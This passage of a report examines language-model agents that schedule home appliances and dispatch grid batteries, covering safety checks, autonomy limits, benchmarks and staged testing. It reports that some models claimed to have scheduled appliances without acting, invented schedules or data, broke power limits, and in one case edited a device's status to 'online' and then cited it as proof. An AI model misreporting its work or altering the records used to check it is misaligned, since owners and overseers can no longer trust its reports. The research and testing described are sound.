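All of these tests ran in simulation and used a dispatching model with 0.83 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a commercial language model. GridAnchor also missed most messages that were outdated but internally consistent, such as a forecast repeated from an hour earlier.

Sometimes the agent produces no usable output for the software to correct. *Large Language Model-Empowered Intelligent Agent for Adaptive Fast-Charging Control of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) describes a design in which fixed rules cap the charging rate, duration and voltage, and stop charging at a maximum temperature. If the model twice fails to produce valid output, the software substitutes 60 seconds of gentle charging, at a rate that would fill the battery in five hours. This default protects the cells, but a safe default for a grid battery depends on what its owner has promised at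 that hour. On the example battery, charging at this rate would draw 20 MW from the grid, possibly during a shortage.

### What a check on a battery must cover

None of these systems covers everything that can go wrong with a grid battery. A complete check needs at least five items, which the example battery illustrates. The battery reports a charge of 60 MWh. Its owner has sold 15 MW of reserve until 20:00, and the battery must be able to sustain that output for an hour. The local transformer can carry 45 MW. An agent proposes to sell 40 MW from 18:00 to 19:00.

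| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 40 MW plus 15 MW of reserve makes 55 MW; the rating is 50 MW | Fails |
| State of charge over the whole commitment | 60 MWh less 40 MWh leaves 20 MWh at 19:00 | Passes |
| Reserve already sold | 15 MW for one hour needs 15 MWh; 20 MWh remain | Passes |
| Network limits | A full call on the reserve sends 55 MW through a 45 MW transformer | Fails |
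| Money at risk | If the true charge is 40 MWh, keeping the reserve leaves the sale 15 MWh short, or $15,000 at $1,000 per MWh | Fails if the owner's limit is $5,000 |

A check that only compared 40 MW with the 50 MW rating would approve this sale. The largest sale that passes all five items is 30 MW. Together with the reserve, it just fits within the transformer's limit. If the battery holds 20 MWh less than reported, the shortfall is 5 MWh, which costs $5,000.

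If the check runs before the market accepts the offer, cutting the sale to 30 MW loses the owner only the revenue from the unsold energy. If it runs only on the setpoint at 18:00, the owner has already sold 40 MWh, and the same cut leaves 10 MWh undelivered, for which the owner pays $10,000. Software that scales back or repairs setpoints can therefore protect the grid at the owner's expense, so the battery's bids need to be checked as well.

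How much energy a battery must set aside for reserve depends on market rules. ERCOT's *Energy Storage Resources* (2026), training material from the Texas grid operator, lists how long a battery must be able to sustain each service: 30 minutes for regulation, one hour for a contingency reserve known as ECRS, and four hours for a slower reserve called Non-Spin. A battery providing 10 MW must therefore set aside 5, 10 or 40 MWh, respectively.

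These rules change, so the check has to be updated. Under an earlier version, 10 MW of ECRS required 20 MWh, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Revised ERCOT state of charge rules an improvement but still impact availability*. A check that still used that figure would block sales that are now allowed. The requirement for regulation service increased instead. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2025) argues for raising the required duration from 15 to 30 minutes, to reduce the risk of losing balance if the central dispatch software is unavailable. An outdated check would reserve only half the required energy and approve sales that leave the owner short.

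Approval can also go out of date within a day. In Texas, the market's software now recalculates every five minutes whether a battery should provide energy or reserve. Canary Media's *Texas’ energy market redesign could leave battery developers in limbo* reports that this can leave a battery with too little charge for the reserve it must provide later in the day, which brings financial penalties. A plan that passed in the morning needs another check each time the battery is switched between energy and reserve.

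Even a complete and current list of limits catches only actions that break one, so it would miss the sale that an agent scheduled from yesterday's prices. To catch that mistake, the software would have to compare the agent's plan with a schedule calculated from a price forecast that the agent did not supply.

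## The case for letting agents act alone within limits

The most permissive of the four views is that an agent may send instructions without a person approving each one, as long as it stays within preset limits. These limits can be much simpler than a physics check, since a few lines of software can enforce a cap on power or a minimum state of charge without simulating the grid.

Supporters give two reasons for letting agents act alone within limits. One is that for small decisions that the owner can undo, an occasional error is less trouble than constant supervision. The other is that an agent can respond to events that nobody foresaw when writing the schedule, such as a power cut or a house full of guests.

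The first reason is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an agent errs with probability p, an average error costs L, and a reviewer catches a share r of the errors. A review that costs c then pays for itself only if

p × r × L > c

If an agent charges a 10 kWh home battery at the wrong hour and pays 20 cents too much per kWh, the error costs $2. If that happens once in 50 decisions and the resident catches every error, each review saves 4 cents on average, too little to justify opening an app. The mistaken sale of 50 MWh cost its owner $9,200. Even if such an error occurs only once in a thousand decisions, a trader who catches every one saves an average of $9.20 per review. Three minutes of the trader's time at $90 an hour cost $4.50, so the review is worth the money only if the trader catches at least about half the errors. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest in homes, which are also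 the source of most of the evidence.

### What the makers of home-energy agents claim

Home battery companies freely advertise autonomy, but their own descriptions often show that the system either includes a confirmation step or isn't a language model.

The home-energy company 1KOMMA5° says its Heartbeat AI works around the clock "without you having to do a thing" (pv magazine Australia, *1komma5 home energy ecosystem optimised with new ai platform*, 2026). Heartbeat makes more than 4.8 million trading decisions a day across Europe, far too many for anyone to approve, but it appears to be conventional trading software. Zendure (2026) says its "AI Energy Agent" schedules the battery automatically. The model behind it forecasts numbers from past numbers.

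Sigenergy (2026) says that its SigenAgent runs "autonomously, around the clock", but the same press release says that the part that plans a household's energy acts only after the user confirms. TaiyangNews' *Sigenergy Launches AI Agent For Solar & Storage* reports that the chief executive, Tony Xu, said the company's own agent, rather than large language models, governs critical operations. Sigenergy claims that average bills fell by about 70.3% at some 2,500 Swedish sites, but doesn't state what it compared them with.

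EcoFlow (2026) builds on language models. A resident might write that they are travelling next week and want low costs, and the system turns this into a plan, which it carries out once the resident confirms. This is level 3, so home products are ahead of grid control rooms if they work as described. The software company EMQX goes further in a marketing example, in which a resident mentions guests tomorrow afternoon and the agent computes a new charging plan, sends the commands and then reports the plan. The listed steps don't include asking for confirmation. Hobbyists are also making their own tools. The forum post *Let OpenClaw control your home* offers free software that lets a general-purpose agent operate household devices.

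At EcoFlow's launch event, the energy YouTuber Felix Goldbach said most users don't want to monitor or adjust their systems constantly. If so, they are unlikely to want to confirm every plan.

### Scheduling a home's appliances

In most research designs, a language model passes a request to an optimiser. In *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025), the model chose the schedule itself. A coordinating agent read the request and fetched Austrian electricity prices for the day's 96 quarter-hours. It then called three specialist agents, for a washing machine, a dishwasher and an electric-car charger, and set the start times.

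Each of the three models tested found the cheapest time to run the washing machine in all five of its runs. With three appliances, Llama-3.3-70B again matched the mathematical optimum every time. Qwen-3-32B scheduled all three appliances in only one run. GPT-OSS-120B never scheduled all three, and in four runs it stopped after scheduling the washing machine.

The task was easier than it sounds. A tool added up the cost of every possible time window, so each specialist only had to pick the lowest total. No power limit prevented the appliances from running together. The cheapest hours happened to fall before the car's deadline, so saving money didn't conflict with having the car ready.

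Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested those choices in more than 1,100 runs, using five models, 12 days of half-hourly British prices and one agent instead of four. On ordinary requests, almost every run scheduled all three appliances, including runs with Qwen-3. The researchers attribute this to the interface, because their agent called tools in a fixed format, whereas the 2025 system extracted commands from free text. When they switched to free text, every model became less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes told the user that it had scheduled the appliance when it had called no tool.

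They then set up 13 conflicts, such as a 9 kW limit for the whole home, a car that could not be fully charged by its deadline, and a request for overnight charging when the calendar showed a 05:30 departure.

| Model | Runs at the exact optimum, ordinary days | Worst excess cost | Conflicts handled correctly | Cost over seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 65% | £24.63 |
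| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0% | 86% | £24.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 4% | 92% | £25.00 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 72% | 123% | 72% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 36% | 9% | 50% | Not tested |

Choosing an agent by the household's electricity bill would favour GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest bill of the three models with a seven-day result but was the worst at respecting limits. It broke the 9 kW limit in every run that tested it, and always followed the request for overnight charging at the expense of the departure. When no valid schedule existed, Qwen-3 invented one in 7 runs and Llama-3.3 in 6, instead of reporting the problem.

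Telling the models that hard limits come before cost helped some and harmed others. GPT-4o-mini began to report every impossible request but kept breaking the power limit. Llama-3.3 went from reporting half of the impossible requests to reporting none.

The seven-day comparison replayed a past week. Each evening, the agents planned the next day using the next day's published prices and a weather forecast. The agents halved the bill, which would have been £51.27 with an off-peak timer and £72.13 if everything had started at once. However, the bill was £24.62 with an optimiser that ignored the home's solar panels and £24.10 with one that had perfect knowledge. The agents don't save more money than conventional software, but they have the advantage that residents can talk to them.

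Jonah and colleagues conclude that an agent may run a home's schedule if separate software with fixed rules checks every schedule before any command goes out. Their study is among the best evidence for autonomy, but this conclusion is close to the view that software should approve actions. The study used archived data and no battery. Several of its models are old, and newer ones would probably break fewer limits.

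Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling*, built a check of this kind for a simulated home in Osaka with three appliances, a heat pump and a 12 kW limit. If a schedule fails, the software tells the model what to change, and after six failed rounds it releases nothing. At first it reported only the first fault it found, and no schedule for the whole home ever passed. Once it listed all the heat-pump settings to revise together, two models from the Qwen 3.5 family passed in all six runs. Their schedules cost 19% and 88% more than the optimum. (Each model produced the same schedule three times, so these are really two results.)

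### Events that nobody planned for

A better argument for agents is that they adapt. In *Evolving LLM-Derived Control Policies for Residential EV Charging and Vehicle-to-Grid Energy Optimization* (2026), a language model that reconsidered every hour when to charge or discharge a car earned 190% of the baseline profit, the most of any method. Its model fees were $8 to $10 per simulated episode, compared with about $0.20 for having a model write the control program in advance.

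Li, Kim and Chen (2026), in *Behavioral Generative Agents for Power Dispatch and Auction*, introduced an unforeseen one-day blackout into a 20-day simulation of a home battery. They wanted to imitate how people behave, not to control equipment. Without help, the model did not empty the battery to supply the home during the blackout. After seeing examples from a stronger model, it did so, and in two of its three assigned personalities it also kept more energy in reserve afterwards.

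The most demanding test is by Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*. They connected agents to a live copy of Home Assistant, free software that runs millions of smart homes, with simulated devices. Each run had three phases:

1. The agent received four hours' warning of a power cut, one hour's warning or none. It was supposed to charge the electric car, whose battery would supply the home.
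2. During the outage, it had to keep critical devices running, such as a breathing machine, without draining the car.
3. When power returned, some devices came back switched off, wrongly set or unreachable. The agent had to restore each to its earlier state, critical ones first.

Each of the nine models was run from 15 sets of starting conditions under each of the three warning times. Every combination was run once with the researchers' instructions and once with a longer version that an automatic optimiser had written after practice on other simulated homes, for a total of 810 runs. The table gives averages for the original instructions before the arrow and for the optimised ones after it.

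| Model | Faults fixed | Critical demand served | Car battery left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96% → 94% | 93% → 77% | 15% → 20% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94% → 94% | 84% → 62% | 20% → 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 82% → 85% | 96% → 88% | 8% → 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% → 89% | 96% → 85% | 16% → 20% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 76% → 72% | 93% → 94% | 9% → 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56% → 29% | 95% → 87% | 7% → 15% |
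| GPT-OSS-20B | 37% → 4% | 92% → 94% | 7% → 7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 30% → 23% | 93% → 91% | 7% → 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20% → 13% | 93% → 89% | 6% → 8% |

With the optimised instructions, six of the nine models clearly saved more of the battery and served less of the critical demand. The study assumes that a family needs 30% charge to drive away, but no model reached that level on average. Qwen3.8-27B came closest, but it left more than a third of critical demand unserved. The change of wording shifted the balance without any resident choosing it, even though a household with someone on a breathing machine would want a different balance from one that may have to flee a wildfire.

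Most of these models are small or medium-sized, and some can run in the home when the internet is down. The strongest models of late 2026 might therefore do much better. All the runs used a single test home. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez did not compare the agents with an ordinary script that saves every device's state before an outage and restores it afterwards. Such a script might have fixed many of the same faults.

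### How the agents failed

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez sorted the failures into six types. The last column below suggests what would have prevented each example.

| Type | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Recommended charging the car, then did nothing, wrongly believing it had no tool for it | Automatic charging after any outage warning |
| Unchecked assumptions | Left the charger at its default rate, so the car reached 49% instead of 69% | The same |
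| Wrong context | Kept the car from charging after the outage, by a rule meant for the outage itself | Automatic return to the normal schedule |
| Misused tools | Sent a list of devices to a tool that accepts one, and succeeded on the third try | The tool's format check, which worked |
| Role drift | Responded to a disaster alert by drafting a software bug report | Automatic charging after any outage warning |
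| Unsafe action | Switched off a refrigerator labelled as critical | A lock on critical devices |

A cap on power or energy would not have prevented any of these. Several were failures to act, which limits on an agent's actions don't prevent.

In the most worrying case, a television's plug did not reconnect after the outage. GPT-5-mini sent a message that changed the plug's recorded status to "online", and later relied on that status as proof that the plug worked. This hardly matters for a television, but if an agent did the same for a grid battery that had lost its connection, the bidding software could keep selling reserve that the battery could not deliver.

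### Where to draw the limits

For a battery, an owner can limit an agent's authority in six ways. The settings here are illustrations for the example battery.

| Limit | Example setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 MW | Caps the effect on the grid at any moment |
| Energy | 10 MWh a day more or less than the approved schedule | Stops small errors from adding up |
| Money at risk | $2,000 a day in possible imbalance charges | Tightens the other limits when prices are high |
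| Duration | Each instruction lapses after 15 minutes | Prevents a forgotten order from running on |
| Reversibility | Anything the owner can't undo needs approval | Keeps binding commitments out of the agent's hands |
| Safe schedule | The battery returns to the last approved schedule if a limit is reached, data are old or the agent stops responding | Gives every failure a known outcome |

The limits work together. At 20 MW, a 15-minute instruction can move at most 5 MWh. The daily limit of 10 MWh may be cautious enough on a mild evening, but when the imbalance price is $1,000 per MWh, the $2,000 limit allows a shortfall of only 2 MWh.

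Limits on energy and money have to cover the whole day as well as each action. An agent that is allowed to risk $50 on each decision could lose $14,400 in a day if it makes 288 decisions.

Ordinary software between the agent and the battery has to enforce these limits. GPT-4o-mini's record with the 9 kW limit shows that instructions alone don't reliably enforce a limit. The false "online" status shows that an agent also shouldn't be able to edit the records that the software uses to check its actions.

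Zhao and colleagues suggest two triggers for returning to a safe schedule: outdated forecasts and measurements that no longer match the plan. If a plan assumes that the example battery will hold 60 MWh at 18:00 and the meter then shows 48 MWh, the battery returns to its safe schedule. Zendure and Sigenergy both advertise backup modes for when the internet connection fails. A lost connection is easy to detect, but these modes don't activate when an agent stays connected and sends poor instructions. A home battery can usually just stop, but a grid battery's safe schedule must also meet its owner's sales commitments.

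### Which battery decisions can be undone

Suppose an agent mistakenly discharges the example battery at 20 MW for five minutes at noon. The owner sells 1.7 MWh, which brings in about $133 at $80 per MWh. With the losses typical of Australian batteries, replacing that energy takes about 2 MWh and costs about $161. The owner has lost about $27 and put some wear on the cells, so the mistake is almost entirely reversible. But if the agent makes the same mistake at 18:00, the price jumps to the Australian cap before the battery has recharged, and the battery then runs out early, the owner misses out on about AU$33,800 in revenue.

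Similarly, draining a home battery on an ordinary night costs a few cents, but if a power cut follows, the household can't recharge it from the grid.

Other decisions are reversible only if somebody notices the mistake. Hornsdale's owner had the wrong droop setting corrected within two days of learning about it, but the setting had by then been wrong for almost four months. The owner's ability to reverse a change is therefore a poor reason to let an agent change controller settings. The small size of a decision can also be misleading, because an error that is minor in one home can have a large effect if thousands of homes run the same agent.

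A bid can't be undone once the market has closed, as the mistaken sale of 50 MWh showed. A commitment to provide reserve is just as binding. Most of a grid battery's income comes from commitments like these, so a rule that lets agents act alone only on reversible decisions leaves them less to do than it first appears.

An agent could still draft bids and revise them any number of times until, say, ten minutes before the market closes. The final version would then go through a physics check or to a trader for review. A trader could easily review bids for Europe's daily auction, but only software could keep up with Australia's five-minute intervals.

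## Whether tests before use predict behaviour in service

All four views rely on testing. Even an agent that only fills in values for a solver has to fill in the right ones. If a person or a physics check must approve each action, the owner needs to know how many bad proposals to expect. If the agent acts alone, tests are the main reason to trust it inside its limits.

In 2026, researchers published several benchmarks for agents in power engineering. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. These benchmarks distinguish weak agents from strong ones fairly well, but they predict poorly how often a strong agent will fail in service.

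### What the benchmarks score

Control-room engineers need to know which equipment failures would overload the rest of the network. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this task in a standard network with 39 nodes and 46 branches (lines and transformers). The agent has to submit the 20 worst of the 1,035 pairs of branches that could fail together. It can rank the pairs with rough screening tools, but it can run only 80 exact calculations to check them. A program the agent can't access then calculates all 1,035 cases and gives credit only for pairs that the agent both checked and submitted.

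| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs | Worst pair checked, relative to the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Simple screen for heavily loaded branches | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| 80 pairs picked at random | 8% | 93% |
| Command-R | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 did best of the language models but worse than a simple rule, and its results varied widely across the eight versions of the network. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a list for only one of the eight versions. Results depend heavily on the choice of score, as the right-hand column shows. A random set of 80 pairs usually includes one nearly as bad as the worst, so a benchmark that scored only the worst pair found would give random search 93%.

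These calculations describe where power flows settle after a failure. They leave out the first seconds, when controllers react and a plant can start to oscillate. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) covers those seconds with two tasks, which each language model attempted ten times. In one, the agent repairs the computer model of a solar plant whose controller settings are far too aggressive. It may change only four settings, in at most five rounds, and the repaired plant model must pass eight standard tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten attempts, and Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

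In the other task, the agent picks the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulates them and compares remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each in nine, Haiku 4.5 in seven and a small Qwen model in none. Most of the failed Haiku and Qwen runs got stuck operating the simulation software. Zhang and colleagues score whether the agent follows the rules separately from whether it succeeds, because an agent that edits a forbidden setting can produce a model that passes the tests but that no grid operator would accept.

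A test score from one generation of models is a poor guide to the next, because newer models can do considerably more. *TuneBench* (Pomarico, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026), developed with Italy's grid operator, gave agents a model of a battery and the responses it should show when its power or voltage setpoint changes. The agents had 15 simulations in which to find settings that reproduced those responses. The settings were deliberately unusual, so that a language model couldn't recall the standard ones. Only Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 reliably matched both responses. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 failed, as did a conventional search algorithm given ten times as many simulations.

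*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) is the broadest of these benchmarks, with 41 types of task, from short-circuit calculations to battery schedules. A program recomputes the engineering quantities in each answer and ignores the agent's explanation. The benchmark can also generate new versions of every task from a secret random seed, so an agent can't have already seen the answers. Three agents, built on GPT-5.5, Composer 2.5 and a free DeepSeek model, averaged 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 on the public tasks and 0.97 to 1.00 on new versions.

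All three agents failed the same public task, which was to schedule electric cars that can feed power back during an outage. Two of them then produced a workable schedule for a new version of the task. One attempt at each version is too few to show whether these agents fail a tenth of such tasks or half of them.

The benchmark's scoring program also contained an error. On a task about locating a fault, it rejected the correct answer, which all three agents had given. The benchmark's reference solver had not exposed the error because it used the same faulty code as the scoring program. This is a common-cause failure, in which two safeguards fail together because both depend on the same faulty component.

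*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and combine records. Real operating data are confidential, so it uses two years of hourly readings and 24,939 reports generated for 761 imaginary devices. An agent has 50 tool calls and five minutes to answer each of 300 questions, and every part of the answer must be right. The best of nine models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 74.2%. It got 85% to 89% on questions about a single device but only 48.7% on questions that compared several. The next-best model got 13.3% on those comparisons. Kimi K3 retrieved about two-thirds of the evidence it needed for them but answered only 2.7% correctly. An aggregator's agent would have to make such comparisons all day. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as the accuracy to expect at any particular utility.

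Averages can also hide a recurring weakness. In *EnergyAgentBench*, Curcio (2026) ran nine models on 70 tasks with live energy data, such as choosing a region for a data centre or explaining a change on the grid. Over 1,414 runs, Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.900, followed by Opus 4.7 at 0.889. But 70% of the 135 failures Curcio classified came from mishandling missing values in a set of cost projections, and another 20% came from committing too early to an explanation.

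Mishandling a missing value can also be expensive for a battery owner. Suppose the price forecast has a gap at 19:00 and the agent fills it with a zero. The solver treats the electricity as free and schedules the example battery to charge at 50 MW. If the price turns out to be $300 per MWh, the owner pays $15,000 for that hour of charging.

Most of these benchmarks test hostile input lightly or not at all. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) sent hostile messages to language models running a simulated nuclear control room, and 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions ended with a safety function lost.

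### When a right answer hides a bad procedure

Mylonas and colleagues included questions about missing data in their tests of the Greek transmission model. In three of 50 such runs, without first calling the retrieval tool, the agent replied that the data were unavailable. The researchers counted these runs as failures for that reason, although the reply was correct because they had chosen periods with missing data. A test that compared only final answers would have passed the agent, which would give the same wrong reply when the data were available if it had this habit. When the researchers removed the software layer that enforced the rules, the same model invented values in all 30 runs with missing data.

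A battery agent could pass a test in a similar way by copying yesterday's schedule instead of calling the solver. Prices follow much the same pattern on ordinary days, so the copied schedule would often be nearly optimal, and the mistake would cost money only when the pattern changed. The test should therefore examine the log as well as the schedule, to confirm that the agent read the current state of charge, used the price forecast for the right day, and recommended the same amount of energy as the solver.

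### What a clean record proves

Mechanical and electrical engineers often demonstrate reliability by running a set number of trials without a failure, a method that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) reviews. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

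p ≈ 3 / n

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses this "rule of three" to set its number of trials. It takes about 300 runs without damage to show that damage occurs in fewer than 1% of runs.

The four language models tested on the Greek system broke no safety rule in 1,416 runs, which puts the upper bound on the rate of violations at 0.21%. An Australian battery makes 105,120 five-minute decisions a year, so at that rate about 220 of them could break a rule.

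| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 105,120 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 27,000 |
| 300 | 1% | about 1,050 |
| 1,416 | 0.21% | about 220 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 32 |
| 315,360 | 0.001% | 1 |

(For ten trials the approximation is too rough, so the table gives the exact value. It applies to the models that succeeded ten times out of ten in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*.)

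The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the results, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. If one of the n runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. For 1,416 runs, that is roughly 350 failures a year.

What counts as a failure also matters. In the Greek tests, ordinary software enforced the rules. Engineers can read this software, which gives them better grounds for trusting it than a count of test runs does. They can't read a language model's judgement in the same way, so the main evidence for the quality of its decisions is a count of failures. That count was much worse, with the four models each failing 6% to 10% of their tasks.

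An owner would need 315,360 decisions without a failure, or three years of operation, to bring the bound down to one failure a year. Few owners will keep the same model for that long. A fleet of 36 batteries would make that many decisions in a month, but the batteries would share the same weather, prices and software, so their decisions would be far from independent.

### Why decisions in service differ from trials

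The figure of 220 assumes that each trial is independent of the rest and that decisions in service resemble the trials. Neither assumption holds.

The 1,416 runs repeated each of the 118 tasks 12 times, and Mylonas and colleagues caution that such repetitions are not independent draws from live operation. A common rough correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of repetitions and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,416 runs are worth about 218 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.4%, or about 1,450 failures a year. If every repetition simply duplicates the first, only 118 trials remain, and the agent could fail more than 2,600 times a year.

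Failures in service also come in clusters. Consecutive decisions use the same price forecast, charge estimate and contract, so one wrong input can spoil a whole day's dispatch. At Hornsdale, a single wrong setting caused shortfalls on 185,738 instructions. An average of 220 failures a year could mean one bad interval every day or two, or a single fault that lasts 18 hours, perhaps during a heatwave.

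The test set may also contain too few of the situations that matter most. Suppose prices spike in 0.2% of intervals, which is about 210 a year, and an agent errs once in 10,000 ordinary intervals but once in 20 during spikes. It would make about 10 errors a year in ordinary intervals and about 10 during spikes, and each error during a spike could cost up to AU$84,600. A random sample of 1,416 intervals would contain only about three spikes, and the agent would make no errors in three out of four such samples. In a test with 300 spikes, it would make about 15 errors. Testers should therefore include a much higher share of difficult intervals than occurs naturally, and report the results for them separately.

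Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse this problem for tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. Applying a clean record to deployment requires what they call the transport assumption, which the test itself can't check. Under this assumption, the chance of success measured in the test is at least as high as the chance in deployment, whatever has happened beforehand.

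They also show that how much can be concluded from an agent's failures in testing depends on whether it keeps its progress between attempts. Suppose a dangerous task has four steps, and an agent has failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results are enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts, but if it keeps each step it completes, the limit is only 10 attempts.

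The same reasoning applies loosely to a wrong dispatch, which usually requires several lapses at once, such as a bad reading, a weak check and a hurried approval. Lapses that clear up within five minutes rarely coincide, but one that lasts for months, like the setting at Hornsdale, is still present when another occurs.

Short tests can also miss failures that develop over days. In *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), agents drive around a simulated city and must keep enough energy for the next day's commute. Of 1,152 runs, 155 failed, 94 of them only because the agent had too little energy left for the next day. The agents' notes generally included the commute. Claude models also relied on a rule that allowed a 10% shortfall, and repeatedly ended up just outside that limit after planning to stay just within it. A battery agent could treat reserve the same way, planning to hold exactly the 20 MWh it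 has promised and ending the evening with 19.

The US Energy Department's office for energy-sector cybersecurity, CESER (2026), and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed a testbed called Stormbreaker to explore such differences before an agent is in use. CESER argues that a conventional benchmark changes only the language model, although results also depend on the instructions, tools and surroundings. Stormbreaker offers two methods. In "configuration transfer", testers vary one or more of these components in a controlled experiment and measure the effect. In "limit discovery", they make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

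For the example battery, limit discovery might start with a price forecast that is five minutes old, then an hour old, then a day old, and record when the agent stops detecting that the forecast is out of date. This would be more useful to the owner than an average score because it shows which conditions the agent's limits must exclude. CESER's announcement of July 2026 describes the testbed but gives no results.

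### A staged test programme

No single test can show whether an agent is ready, so an owner can extend its authority in stages, each with a measurable condition. The figures below are illustrations for the example battery, not an industry standard.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent plans 300 past days, seeing only what was known at the time | No plan breaks a limit or a commitment, and income is at least 98% of the existing program's |
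| Injected faults | Testers add stale, missing or wrong data and broken tools to a simulation, with 300 trials of each fault | No unsafe instruction gets past the checks |
| Shadow running | The agent works on live data for 90 days, but its instructions go only to a log | No proposal would have broken a limit, and staff have explained every large difference from the actual dispatch |
| Small live limits | The agent controls up to 2 MW for 90 days, with at most $400 a day at risk | No breach, and the battery returns to its safe schedule in every monthly drill |
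| Wider limits | The owner raises the limits in steps | The same conditions at each step, and a breach sends the agent back to shadow running |

Replay is cheap, and the owner can include every price spike on record. The days should be more recent than the model's training data, because the model may otherwise have learned the outcomes in training. If the agent fails and the owner rewrites its instructions, the next test needs new days. Repeating the same 300 days until the agent passes fits the instructions to those days, and the 1% bound no longer applies. Replay also can't show how the agent's own bids would have changed prices.

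Fault tests cover conditions that history may not contain, such as a reported state of charge that is wrong by 20 MWh. With ten kinds of fault, 300 trials of each come to 3,000 runs, or about two days of computing at a minute per run. The existing bidding program should undergo the same tests. *ANI-Gamut* tests each version of a system on an identical set of faults, so that researchers can compare the versions case by case. The comparison then depends only on the cases where the results differ. If the old program fails on ten faults that the agent handles, and the agent fails on two that the old program handles, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time between equally reliable programs.

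Shadow running, in which the agent operates beside the live system without any authority, exposes the agent to real delays, broken data feeds and surprises. It gives less statistical assurance than its 25,920 decisions suggest. If an error typically affects a whole day, the sample is 90 days, and the bound is 3.3%, or about 12 bad days a year. The existing program also still controls the battery, so the agent starts each interval from a charge level that the program's decisions produced, and the test doesn't show how the agent would handle the results of its own errors.

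This stage is a good time to check whether the agent's confidence indicates when it may be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines calibration as the match between stated confidence and actual success, scored as 1 minus the average gap between them. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations made with 90% confidence prove right, as do 60 of 100 made with 60% confidence. The gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the score is 0.95. An agent with a high score and a wide spread of confidence could pass its doubtful cases to a trader. The paper also weights failures by severity, so a missed reserve commitment would count more than a slightly late charge.

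Live limits are needed because only live operation shows how the battery and the market respond to the agent. The 3/n rule can help to set them. If n days have passed without a bad one, the owner can expect at most 365 × 3/n bad days a year. If software outside the agent caps the loss on any day at C, and the owner can accept a loss of L a year, then

C ≤ L × n / 1,095

If the acceptable loss is $5,000 a year, 90 clean days of shadow running justify a cap of about $410 a day. Another 90 clean days with live authority raise it to about $820. The $2,000 limit suggested earlier for an agent acting alone would require 438 clean days in total.

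This calculation treats days as independent and assumes that next year will resemble the test period, so an owner who tested only through a mild spring should not count those days towards a summer limit. The calculation also covers only money. A missed reserve call can harm the grid without costing the owner much, so commitments to supply reserve need their own condition.

### Retesting after a change

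A clean test record applies only to the combination of model, instructions and tools that was tested. In *DynaDrive-Bench*, adding a one-sentence reminder about the energy reserve cut failures to keep enough energy for the next day by 40% to 68% in the three agents tested. A different wording could presumably do as much harm. In the home outage tests, rewriting the instructions changed the balance between saving the car's battery and powering critical devices.

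The software around a model also affects its test scores. Trashchenkov ran four models in two harnesses, the programs that pass a model its task and carry out its tool calls. GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 in one and 0.44 in the other, and every model did worse in the second, which was designed for editing code. Trashchenkov ran each combination only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The errors included a fault current a thousand times too small and schedules that broke a battery's charge limits.

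An owner may not know when a supplier updates a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. Zhang and colleagues list such updates among the reasons why repeated runs of the same task can differ. A contract that fixes the model version helps, as does running a short set of standard tests every night and suspending the agent's authority if the results shift.

After a known change of model, prompt or tool, the owner should repeat all the replay and fault tests, then run the agent in shadow mode for a period and restart the count of clean days from zero. The owner should do the same after new market rules or firmware updates, because these change the effects of the agent's decisions. This is inconvenient, but skipping it would mean assuming that the new version is as reliable as the old one, which is what the tests are meant to establish.

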